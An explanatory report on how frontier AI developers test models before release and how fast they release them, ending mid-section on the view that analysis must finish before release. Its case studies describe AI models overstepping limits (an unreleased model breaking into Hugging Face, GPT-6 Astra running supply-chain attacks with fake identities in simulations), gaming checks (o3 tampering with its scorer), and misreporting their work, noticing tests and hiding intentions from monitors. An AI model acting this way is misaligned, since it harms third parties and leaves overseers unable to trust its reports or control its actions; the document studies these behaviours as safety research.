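# Safety analysis before release and the speed of release cycles at frontier AI developers

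## From a trained model to a release, and three ways to organise the work

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A frontier developer may now release a new model only weeks after its last one, and much of the safety work on the new model has to fit within that interval, called the release cycle. Engineers who build aircraft, nuclear plants or railway signals spend months or years working out how a system might do harm before anyone uses it. Their work is called safety-critical engineering because the failure of these systems can kill.

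People who study AI safety disagree about how to respond to the difference. Some want frontier developers to finish their analysis before release, as an aircraft maker must. Others think small, early releases teach things no analysis would reveal, and others expect better tools to make it possible to finish the analysis in the weeks available. All three groups borrow from older arguments about how to organise engineering work, so it helps to know those arguments and what a developer does in those weeks.

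### The steps before a release

A developer first pre-trains a large language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips and produces a model that can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. This further training shapes the model's behaviour and now also adds a good deal of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the company's faster pace of release to advances in reasoning models, which can produce new abilities with less training than before.

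During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one moment, and these let testers start early. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside red-teamers (people who deliberately try to make a system fail) worked on successive snapshots from different stages of training and safety work, according to the company's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. These early testers examine a model that the developer won't release. Training continues after they finish with a snapshot, and it can change both what the model can do and what it refuses to do. The developer therefore also needs tests on something close to the final version. The time testers get with that version, called the review window, has varied a great deal between releases.

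Most of the tests are evaluations, structured measurements of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes starting with automated evaluations, with scores fixed in advance that would suggest a dangerous level of ability. A low score can help rule out that level, but a high score does not prove the model has reached it, so OpenAI also weighs slower, more expensive evidence: red-teaming by human experts, consultations, and long evaluations by outside organisations.

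The result depends heavily on elicitation, which means using good prompts and the right software tools to get a model to perform at its best. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. Rushing elicitation makes that bound less accurate. Anthropic's public log of policy changes (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic had also finished one round of evaluations three days past its own three-month limit. It attributed the delay to better elicitation and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid hurried work.

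The next piece is safeguards, mainly classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), limits on who may use what, and monitoring of accounts after release. A team can build much of this before it is needed. In the same 2024 entry, Anthropic published a four-layer design for safeguards that its models did not yet require. But red-teamers cannot attack a filter before it exists, and when they get past it, the team has to repair it and let them try again. Their attacks also take longer than they used to. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a model may answer the first question properly and give harmful help only after a user has reframed the request several times, so a test with single prompts would miss the failure.

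A developer's own staff usually start using a model long before its public release. This stage, called internal deployment, has also become a checkpoint for safety review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, it relies on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments without live internet access, because it cannot yet trust the model to behave well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment.

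The release then needs approval. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployment decisions. The developer then publishes a system card, which reports on the tests and safeguards, and opens access, often in stages. A few vetted organisations may get the model first, or the general version may have filters that the developer lifts for trusted users.

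Much of this work can overlap. Automated evaluations can run on every checkpoint, and staff can draft the system card while red-teamers are still working. The waiting comes at the end, because the most important evaluations require the final or near-final checkpoint. Developers need those results to decide how dangerous the model is. To decide whether the safeguards are good enough, they need both that danger rating and the results of attacks on the safeguards. They can sign off only when all of this is done. If they train the model further at a late stage, even to fix a safety problem, the earlier results may no longer hold.

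Some safety checks now also take place before or during training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in late 2026 Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks because it had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training starts. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations examine checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and one of them will study models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

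### Capability thresholds

The developer's safety framework ties these steps to a decision. It is a public document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do when it finds them. Its key element is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework, nine of which used thresholds. California law and the EU's code of practice now also call for such frameworks.

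OpenAI's framework, dated April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model is High in biology if it could give a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI will not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it was still classifying models under the old one that September.

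Anthropic links thresholds to releases more loosely. Version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, what the whole industry should do, which is mostly to make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely. It does not promise to meet the industry standard on its own. Its main analysis, the Risk Report, comes out every three to six months regardless of the release schedule. A new model gets a separate risk analysis on release if it is significantly more capable than the models Anthropic has analysed in public. A modest upgrade can therefore be released with a system card and rely on an existing analysis, which saves time if the upgrade is in fact modest.

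Google DeepMind bases its approach on Critical Capability Levels. To set them, it identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. METR quotes this definition from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1, in April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. Google DeepMind (2025) writes that it also applies some mitigations as part of normal development, before a model reaches a critical level.

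Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is a judgement, and one that has become less certain. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its research-automation thresholds, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. OpenAI has at times treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not show otherwise.

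### Waterfall development and the V-model

Software engineers have argued about when to check a system since at least 1970. That year Winston Royce, who managed large software projects for spacecraft, published a diagram of development as a sequence of stages, each finished before the next begins: requirements, analysis, design, coding, testing and operation. Others later named it the waterfall. Royce wrote that this simple form "is risky and invites failure", though many took it for his recommendation. Testing comes at the end, so until then the team has only analysed the program's behaviour and not seen it. If the tests go badly, the team may have to return to the design or even the requirements, and Royce warned that a project's time or cost could double. One of his remedies was to do the job twice, starting with a quick pilot version.

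Safety analysis fits the waterfall well in one respect. It happens early, on paper, when the team can still change the design easily. Analysts work from a specification (a written statement of what the system must and must not do, precise enough to test against) and a design that assigns a function to each part. Before any of the parts exist, they can go through the design and ask what would happen if each part failed.

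The V-model, which spread through systems engineering in the 1980s and 1990s, keeps the same stages but arranges them in a V. Design runs down the left arm, from requirements to system design to individual components. Testing runs up the right arm, and each test is matched to the design stage across from it. Unit tests check components against the component design, integration tests check the assembled system against the system design, and acceptance tests check the whole against the original requirements. If the analysis on the left produces a rule that train doors must stay locked above walking pace, a test on the right checks that rule, and an auditor can trace the rule to its test. Standards for railway software and car electronics follow this pattern.

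### Iterative development

Royce's worry about late surprises is a reason to build in rounds. Barry Boehm, an engineer at the aerospace firm TRW, developed this idea most carefully in the 1980s with his spiral model. In each turn of the spiral, a team sets objectives, compares ways of meeting them, identifies the largest risks, and addresses those risks with prototypes or simulations before building further and planning the next turn. Risk determines how much work each turn contains, so a team with one major uncertainty tackles it first and leaves the routine parts for later. Safety analysis is repeated in each turn on a more developed version of the system, though in the early turns this may be only a rough prototype.

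Agile methods, which took their name from a manifesto by seventeen software developers in 2001, shortened the rounds to a few weeks and put working software ahead of thorough documents. Agile teams can analyse the safety of a running program, which Royce's analysts could not. But their specifications are less stable, and every round changes the software that the previous round's analysis described. A separate literature examines whether agile teams can do safety-critical work under those conditions.

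### Lean development

Lean development comes from car factories. Toyota's engineers, especially Taiichi Ohno, cut the stock of half-finished parts by making things in small batches as the next station needed them, and they let any worker who saw a defect stop the line. Mary and Tom Poppendieck carried the approach into software in 2003. They counted partly finished work and waiting as waste, and advised teams to put off decisions they could not easily reverse until they knew more. In 2011 the entrepreneur Eric Ries popularised the "minimum viable product", the version of a product that lets a company learn the most about its customers for the least effort.

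The two ends of this tradition handle safety differently. On Toyota's line, checking is part of the work and a defect goes no further, so safety analysis on this model is continuous and covers each small piece as workers make it. A company releases a minimum viable product partly to learn from customers what is wrong with it, so much of the safety analysis comes after release and draws on records of use. These records are the best evidence available about what people really do with a product, but they exist only once people have used it. Developers who follow a policy of iterative deployment, releasing successive systems and improving the safeguards based on what they learn from use, are closer to Ries than to Ohno.

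### Why a frontier model fits none of them

A frontier release combines elements of all three. Pre-training is like a waterfall stage, a long and very expensive pass that nobody wants to repeat. Further training runs in rounds, and staged access followed by monitoring resembles the lean approach. But all three are based on engineers deciding what the system will do and then building it, which fits frontier models poorly.

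Frontier developers write down how they want a model to behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution, but they don't derive the model from that text the way a programmer derives code from a specification. Training adjusts a vast number of numerical weights until the model's behaviour is close to what the developer wanted, and testers then measure how close. On the V-model, this leaves an imprecise version of the requirements at the top of the left arm and almost nothing below it. Testers can't check a component against its design, because no one designed the components.

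The top is also unclear because safety standards begin with a product's intended use and then its foreseeable misuse. The list of possible misuses is far longer for a general-purpose model than for a train door. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that a general-purpose model's abilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other systems it feeds into. They find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations have no systematic list of misuse scenarios.

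Iterative development comes closest, but it assumes that each round's changes are local. A programmer who adds a payment page can usually argue that the search function hasn't changed. Another week of reinforcement learning may shift weights throughout the model, and the developer can only find out what else changed by testing again. Small batches have a similar problem, because a developer can limit who uses a model, but the model's unplanned abilities arrive together with the planned ones.

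On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after evaluations from the past few days, it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical ability in cyberattacks. By 1 September it had run more tests and, in *Path to Astra*, designated Astra its first Critical model. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI learned this by testing a model that already existed, but its rule for Critical models calls for safeguards during development, part of which was by then over. Constantin reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and made a new form of monitoring compulsory, which required roughly 20% more computing.

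The same gap had already caused an accident that summer, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as reported by Constantin, the company had underestimated what it could do. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It doubted that these documents could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

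## How long reviews have lasted and what they found, from GPT-4 to GPT-6

The safety documents that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 would have to be based on test results, but outsiders can seldom tell how long a developer spent collecting them. System cards list what testers found but rarely give the number of days they worked. Most of the available figures for releases from 2023 to 2025 come from staff and testers who spoke to newspapers anonymously. The evidence for 2026 is better because OpenAI has dated some of its decisions and outside testers have described how much time they had.

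The figures also measure different things. A developer may count all the months between the end of training and release, when it is both testing the model and still shaping its behaviour. A newspaper may count only the days the company's own team spent on dangerous-capability evaluations, or the days an outside tester had access to the model. The often-quoted drop from six months for GPT-4 to one week for GPT-4o compares a whole period of safety work with a single round of evaluations.

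### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Testers later told the Financial Times that they had six months with the model, a figure repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. This is consistent with the dates and with the six months of work on the model's behaviour that OpenAI mentioned in its launch announcement.

One tester added that some dangerous abilities had come to light only two months into the work. People who want longer reviews often cite this account, but it is one anonymous person's memory of events more than two years earlier, without details of which abilities these were or why they took so long to find. The testers may have needed two months of searching, or OpenAI may have improved the model in the meantime and given them a stronger checkpoint. A shorter review of a finished model would have missed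 the abilities only in the first case.

OpenAI also brought in more than 50 outside experts. ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own, for instance by copying itself to a new server or raising money, and judged it ineffective at this. Although six months were available, the group tested only earlier versions of the model, not the one released, and could not fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples to bring out hidden abilities). OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the released version had improvements relevant to what had limited the earlier ones.

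OpenAI's review of GPT-4 did not cover every version in use. Microsoft opened a chat version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Within days Bing had threatened some users and declared its love to a New York Times columnist, and Microsoft cut the length of conversations. Five weeks after the launch, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, which it had adapted for search. OpenAI's months of work on its own version did not prevent these problems.

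### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July the Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that the company had pressed its safety staff to finish the dangerous-capability evaluations in time for a fixed launch date. Staff had received invitations to a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the evaluation team, also anonymous, confirmed that the evaluations took one week, and thought this was enough time to complete them but agreed that the schedule had been squeezed. A named spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful.

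The press account omits the outside red-teaming of GPT-4o, which ran from early March to late June 2024, according to OpenAI's documents. It began more than two months before the model's release and continued for six weeks afterwards. Much of the later work concerned the voice features, which OpenAI released after the text version. The single week covered the formal evaluations against OpenAI's capability thresholds.

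Those evaluations rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three areas that OpenAI then tracked: cyberattacks, autonomy, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. No catastrophe followed in any of these areas, but that doesn't show a week was enough. The model was so far below the dangerous levels that a careless review would probably have produced the same ratings as a careful one. GPT-4o's best-known failure, an April 2025 update that made it flatter its users, was outside the tracked areas.

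### o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, sometimes less than a week, to test its next models. The first of these due for release was o3, a reasoning model released on 16 April. According to City AM, an unnamed current tester called the haste "reckless". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the race between developers and the lack of any law requiring them to tell the public what their models can do.

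OpenAI replied that automated tools had made its testing more efficient and that it tested near-final versions of its models. A former member of its technical staff objected in the Financial Times that a company should not release a model different from the one it evaluated. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the models it launched. None of this contradicts the testers, because a company can automate many of its tests and still give people very little time.

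The most specific criticism concerned biology. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that the company had fine-tuned only an older, weaker model to find out how dangerous it could become in expert hands, and so might be underestimating the danger of its newer models. His complaint was about elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full capabilities. OpenAI could have put more effort into this without lengthening its reviews, and longer reviews alone would not have guaranteed it.

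On the day of release, METR gave the anonymous testers some support. It wrote in its report on o3 that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time, using only simple agent software, and that it expected more effort to draw out higher performance. It still found that o3 tried to cheat in between 1 and 2 per cent of its attempts at tasks, for example by tampering with the code that scored it. A short review can therefore find a serious fault, but METR could not say how many others a longer one would have found.

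### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has given dates for the main steps in its review of GPT-6 Astra, which it first suspected of being Critical in cyberattack capability and then designated as such. On Friday 7 August 2026, the company told Axios that it would expand its tests, slow development, and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). A White House official said OpenAI also told the administration that the release would be late. OpenAI announced the Critical designation on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

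That is 27 days, or 20 working days counting both ends. This is the time OpenAI took to respond to the alarm raised by earlier tests, so it is only part of the review. It overlapped with a two-week halt to some of the company's training.

Some of that time went on replacing tests that no longer measured anything. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that memory may have inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded by using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August, after the model's training data ended.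 Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

Security experts at OpenAI then tested Astra in a laboratory on real, well-protected software, without giving it any hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts later found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official version's protections, so they asked the model to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. An attack on an operating system took less than 12 hours. The tests took a few days of machine time, but people had to choose the targets, watch the runs and notice that the browser was the wrong build, and those steps are harder to speed up.

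The tests of Astra's behaviour were largely reassuring. To see whether the model would repeat the conduct behind the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave it extremely hard hacking puzzles alongside an easier, forbidden target (a honeypot). GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. It flagged neither model at the highest level, where the misbehaviour forms part of a wider plan.

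When testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, a standard rule puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For 54,218 tasks, that is roughly 55 failures per million, and users can quickly give a popular coding agent a million tasks. The rule assumes that the model behaves in the trial as it would in use. In 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, and found that its checks would probably not catch such concealment reliably. OpenAI has not seen Astra do this unprompted.

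Outside testers had much less time than OpenAI. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days with a near-final version, two of them with fast access. In one of its scenarios, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on the effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this high level of awareness and the short testing time, the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

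The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a more worrying result. It simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which the model appeared to have been given internet access by accident, and watched for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI ran the tests before the release, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. OpenAI included a summary in the system card on release day, and AISI published its own account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, on 28 September.

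Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, by AISI's later count, Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The system card gives lower figures, which show that the rate depends on the set-up. It records such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes took this as consent, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic.

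AISI's main caveat is that the model may have acted as it did because it had detected the simulation. The institute was still running experiments on this when OpenAI released the model. It was also unable to finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks, and wrote that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

The same model, facing a similar temptation, made no attacks in OpenAI's honeypot and many in AISI's simulation. A review that included only one of these tests would have been misleading, however long it lasted. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the contrast as a sign that OpenAI had trained away the particular faults it knew about and left the underlying tendency in place. It cites the steep drop on the honeypot and the much smaller gains in realistic office tasks.

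The argument is partly persuasive but overstated. OpenAI built several of its tests after training had finished, and it denies creating training exercises to match the honeypot, although it did penalise cheating in general. The post also treats minor misbehaviour as equally common in both models, but OpenAI's figures show that it fell from 19.5 to 13.6 per cent of tasks. AISI's result is harder to explain away, and AISI wrote that finding new kinds of failure, rather than variants of known ones, remains unsolved.

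OpenAI released the model anyway. It relied on the safeguards that AISI had switched off, and on a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations was to get access first, followed by paying users over the next few days. AISI agreed that the standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, but warned that monitoring and sealed test environments could become less reliable as models improve.

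### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September, 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Unlike the accounts of GPT-4o and o3, this one comes from a named official. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes at length. She said GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes reached for outside tools when that might be unsafe. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* quotes her as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

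OpenAI's own staff found these problems before release, in a cycle measured in weeks, and the company acted on them, which is good evidence that a fast review can work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also lost little by industry standards. It gave up one version but hoped to keep the base model, the most expensive part, and put it through further reinforcement learning. The choice would have been harder if the fault had been in the base model.

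Neither press account includes scores, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or exactly what the standard is. GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, were on the market by late November 2026. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary of the review, which said that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That looks like a milder form of the dishonesty that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the release.

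The review also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model released by OpenAI to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which the company's framework compares to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at hiding its intentions from monitors that read its reasoning. Both new models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests. OpenAI responded by making them refuse more of the high-risk ones, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial remedy.

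AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated break-in, a company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted weakness. The model took over the network in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

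Mathur qualifies this result in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, explaining that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no passwords. AISI plans to correct the error and to test starting points both inside and outside the network. An evaluator with a release date to meet might well not have time to rebuild the test and run it again.

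### The time outside testers get

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a benchmark of at least 20 working days for most outside evaluations of a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports much shorter windows in practice. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. Apollo and AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September.

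METR had better access to GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Its access began four weeks before the release, matching the 20 working days in the code. OpenAI also confirmed that METR's findings did not conflict with the company's internal results, so METR did not have to rely solely on its own measurements. A year later, Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model. Two cases with different testers and different questions can't establish a trend, but they show that longer reviews had not become the rule.

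According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing benchmarks and basic prompting, which find obvious weaknesses and give a rough idea of a model's abilities. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build software that lets the model use its abilities fully, or repeat a test that went wrong. The typical error is to miss a dangerous ability. Too little time can also lead evaluators to overstate a danger, because they can't check a surprising result.

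With a longer testing window, the model is more likely to change before release, as GPT-4 did after ARC Evals tested it. Long access also takes up the developer's staff time and can delay the release. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems, and suggest matching access to the size of the change. A minor update might need only basic access, while a model with a large jump in ability would need deeper access and more information.

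Two government institutes, AISI and its American counterpart, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before the models were released in late 2024. AISI published the results on 19 November and 18 December, in both cases after the model's release. The institutes noted that their time and resources had been limited and that more of either might have widened their findings.

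OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, after the product launched in July 2025. CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit them. Further analysis showed that an attacker who combined the flaws with instructions that hijack the agent could take over the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI had early access to the product, which helped it understand how the system worked, but it identified the flaws during the later testing. OpenAI does not say how long the early access lasted.

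The developer also reviews what outside testers publish. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its GPT-5 report, a condition METR had not accepted for its other published reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes the contract terms, which require testers to submit publications for written approval and treat anything an unreleased model produces as confidential. OpenAI gives accuracy and confidentiality as its reasons for the review. It pays testers, and no payment depends on the result.

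These terms make it hard to tell why a tester has published nothing alarming about a model. It may have found nothing, run out of time, or failed to get approval. Some unfavorable findings have still been published, as the AISI and Apollo passages in the Astra system card show.

### Release cycles in 2025 and 2026

The release dates come from the developers' own announcements and are firm, even where the length of the review is uncertain. The table covers the main general-purpose releases of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. It omits smaller and specialised models such as o3-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Including them would shorten the intervals between releases.

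| Developer | Releases in 2025 | Days between releases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | 48, 113, 97, 29 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (22 May), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) | 87, 75, 55, 56 | 68 |

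OpenAI took 237 days to go from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, and another 189 to reach GPT-4o. Google appears slower in 2025, with 238 days between the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. But it released revised versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and June under the same name, so counting only new names can hide changes that matter for safety.

OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by about the end of April 2026. The GPT-5.6 models followed, then GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, and the GPT-6.2 models by late November. These five releases came over roughly seven months, or one every seven to eight weeks. OpenAI planned a sixth for October but cancelled it. AISI took about three of these release cycles to build Zero Energy.

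A developer could in principle review each model for months while still releasing something every few weeks, because teams can work on several models at once. Related models can also share much of the review work. OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the same appendix of the Astra system card, rated them High in cyberattacks and biology, and gave them the safeguards it had already designed for the GPT-5.6 models. It ran no separate Critical-level biology tests on Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the High level.

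The pace of releases affects what reviewers must look for. OpenAI released its first model with High ability in cyberattacks in February 2026 and its first with Critical ability in September, so it had about seven months between needing safeguards for the first level and needing them for the second.

### Late and missing system cards

For several releases, the public could not check the review on launch day. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. Its deep research tool, which browses the web and writes reports, reached subscribers on 2 February 2025, and the card followed 23 days later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a card, saying the model was not at the frontier.

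Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its name for the same kind of document, on 16 April. The company explained that the March release was experimental, although anyone could use it. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all significant new models, and critics questioned whether the promise was meaningful if a developer could avoid it by calling a release experimental.

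xAI took longer with Grok 4, which it launched on 9 July 2025 with claims to be the most capable model in the world. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly for releasing it without any safety documentation. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but it had not published the results. The model card appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

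Google and xAI may have finished all their tests before release and published their cards late because they were slow to write up the results. Hendrycks's statement is some evidence of that for xAI. But readers then have only the company's word that the tests were finished in time, and a team that is still writing up its results after launch may notice too late that something is missing.

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on the day of release and has kept correcting it since. Six days later it rewrote parts of the section on alignment to make clear that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it replaced some health scores after finding that it had configured the tests wrongly. These corrections are small and openly listed, but a slower review might have caught such problems before publication.

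Since January 2026 a Californian law, SB 53, has required frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model. The largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They do not have to disclose how many days those evaluators had.

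## The view that the safety analysis must be finished before release

People who hold this view want developers to work as safety engineers do. Before testing a system, safety engineers work out how it could do harm, and they keep it out of use until they can show that they have blocked those routes. More days of testing would not satisfy people who hold this view, because a test shows how a model behaved only in the situations that somebody thought to try. If a frontier developer can't finish the analysis within one release cycle, they think it should release models less often.

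### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson made this argument in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, explaining why he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He wrote that OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*. He wants "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

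In a radio interview with NPR, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that the policy had worked well for chatbots, but that agents now take actions in the world and need much more rigour than they did even a few months earlier. He pointed to commercial aviation, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other checks catch the mistake. He also thinks a major loss of control over AI would do more harm than a single reactor meltdown, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

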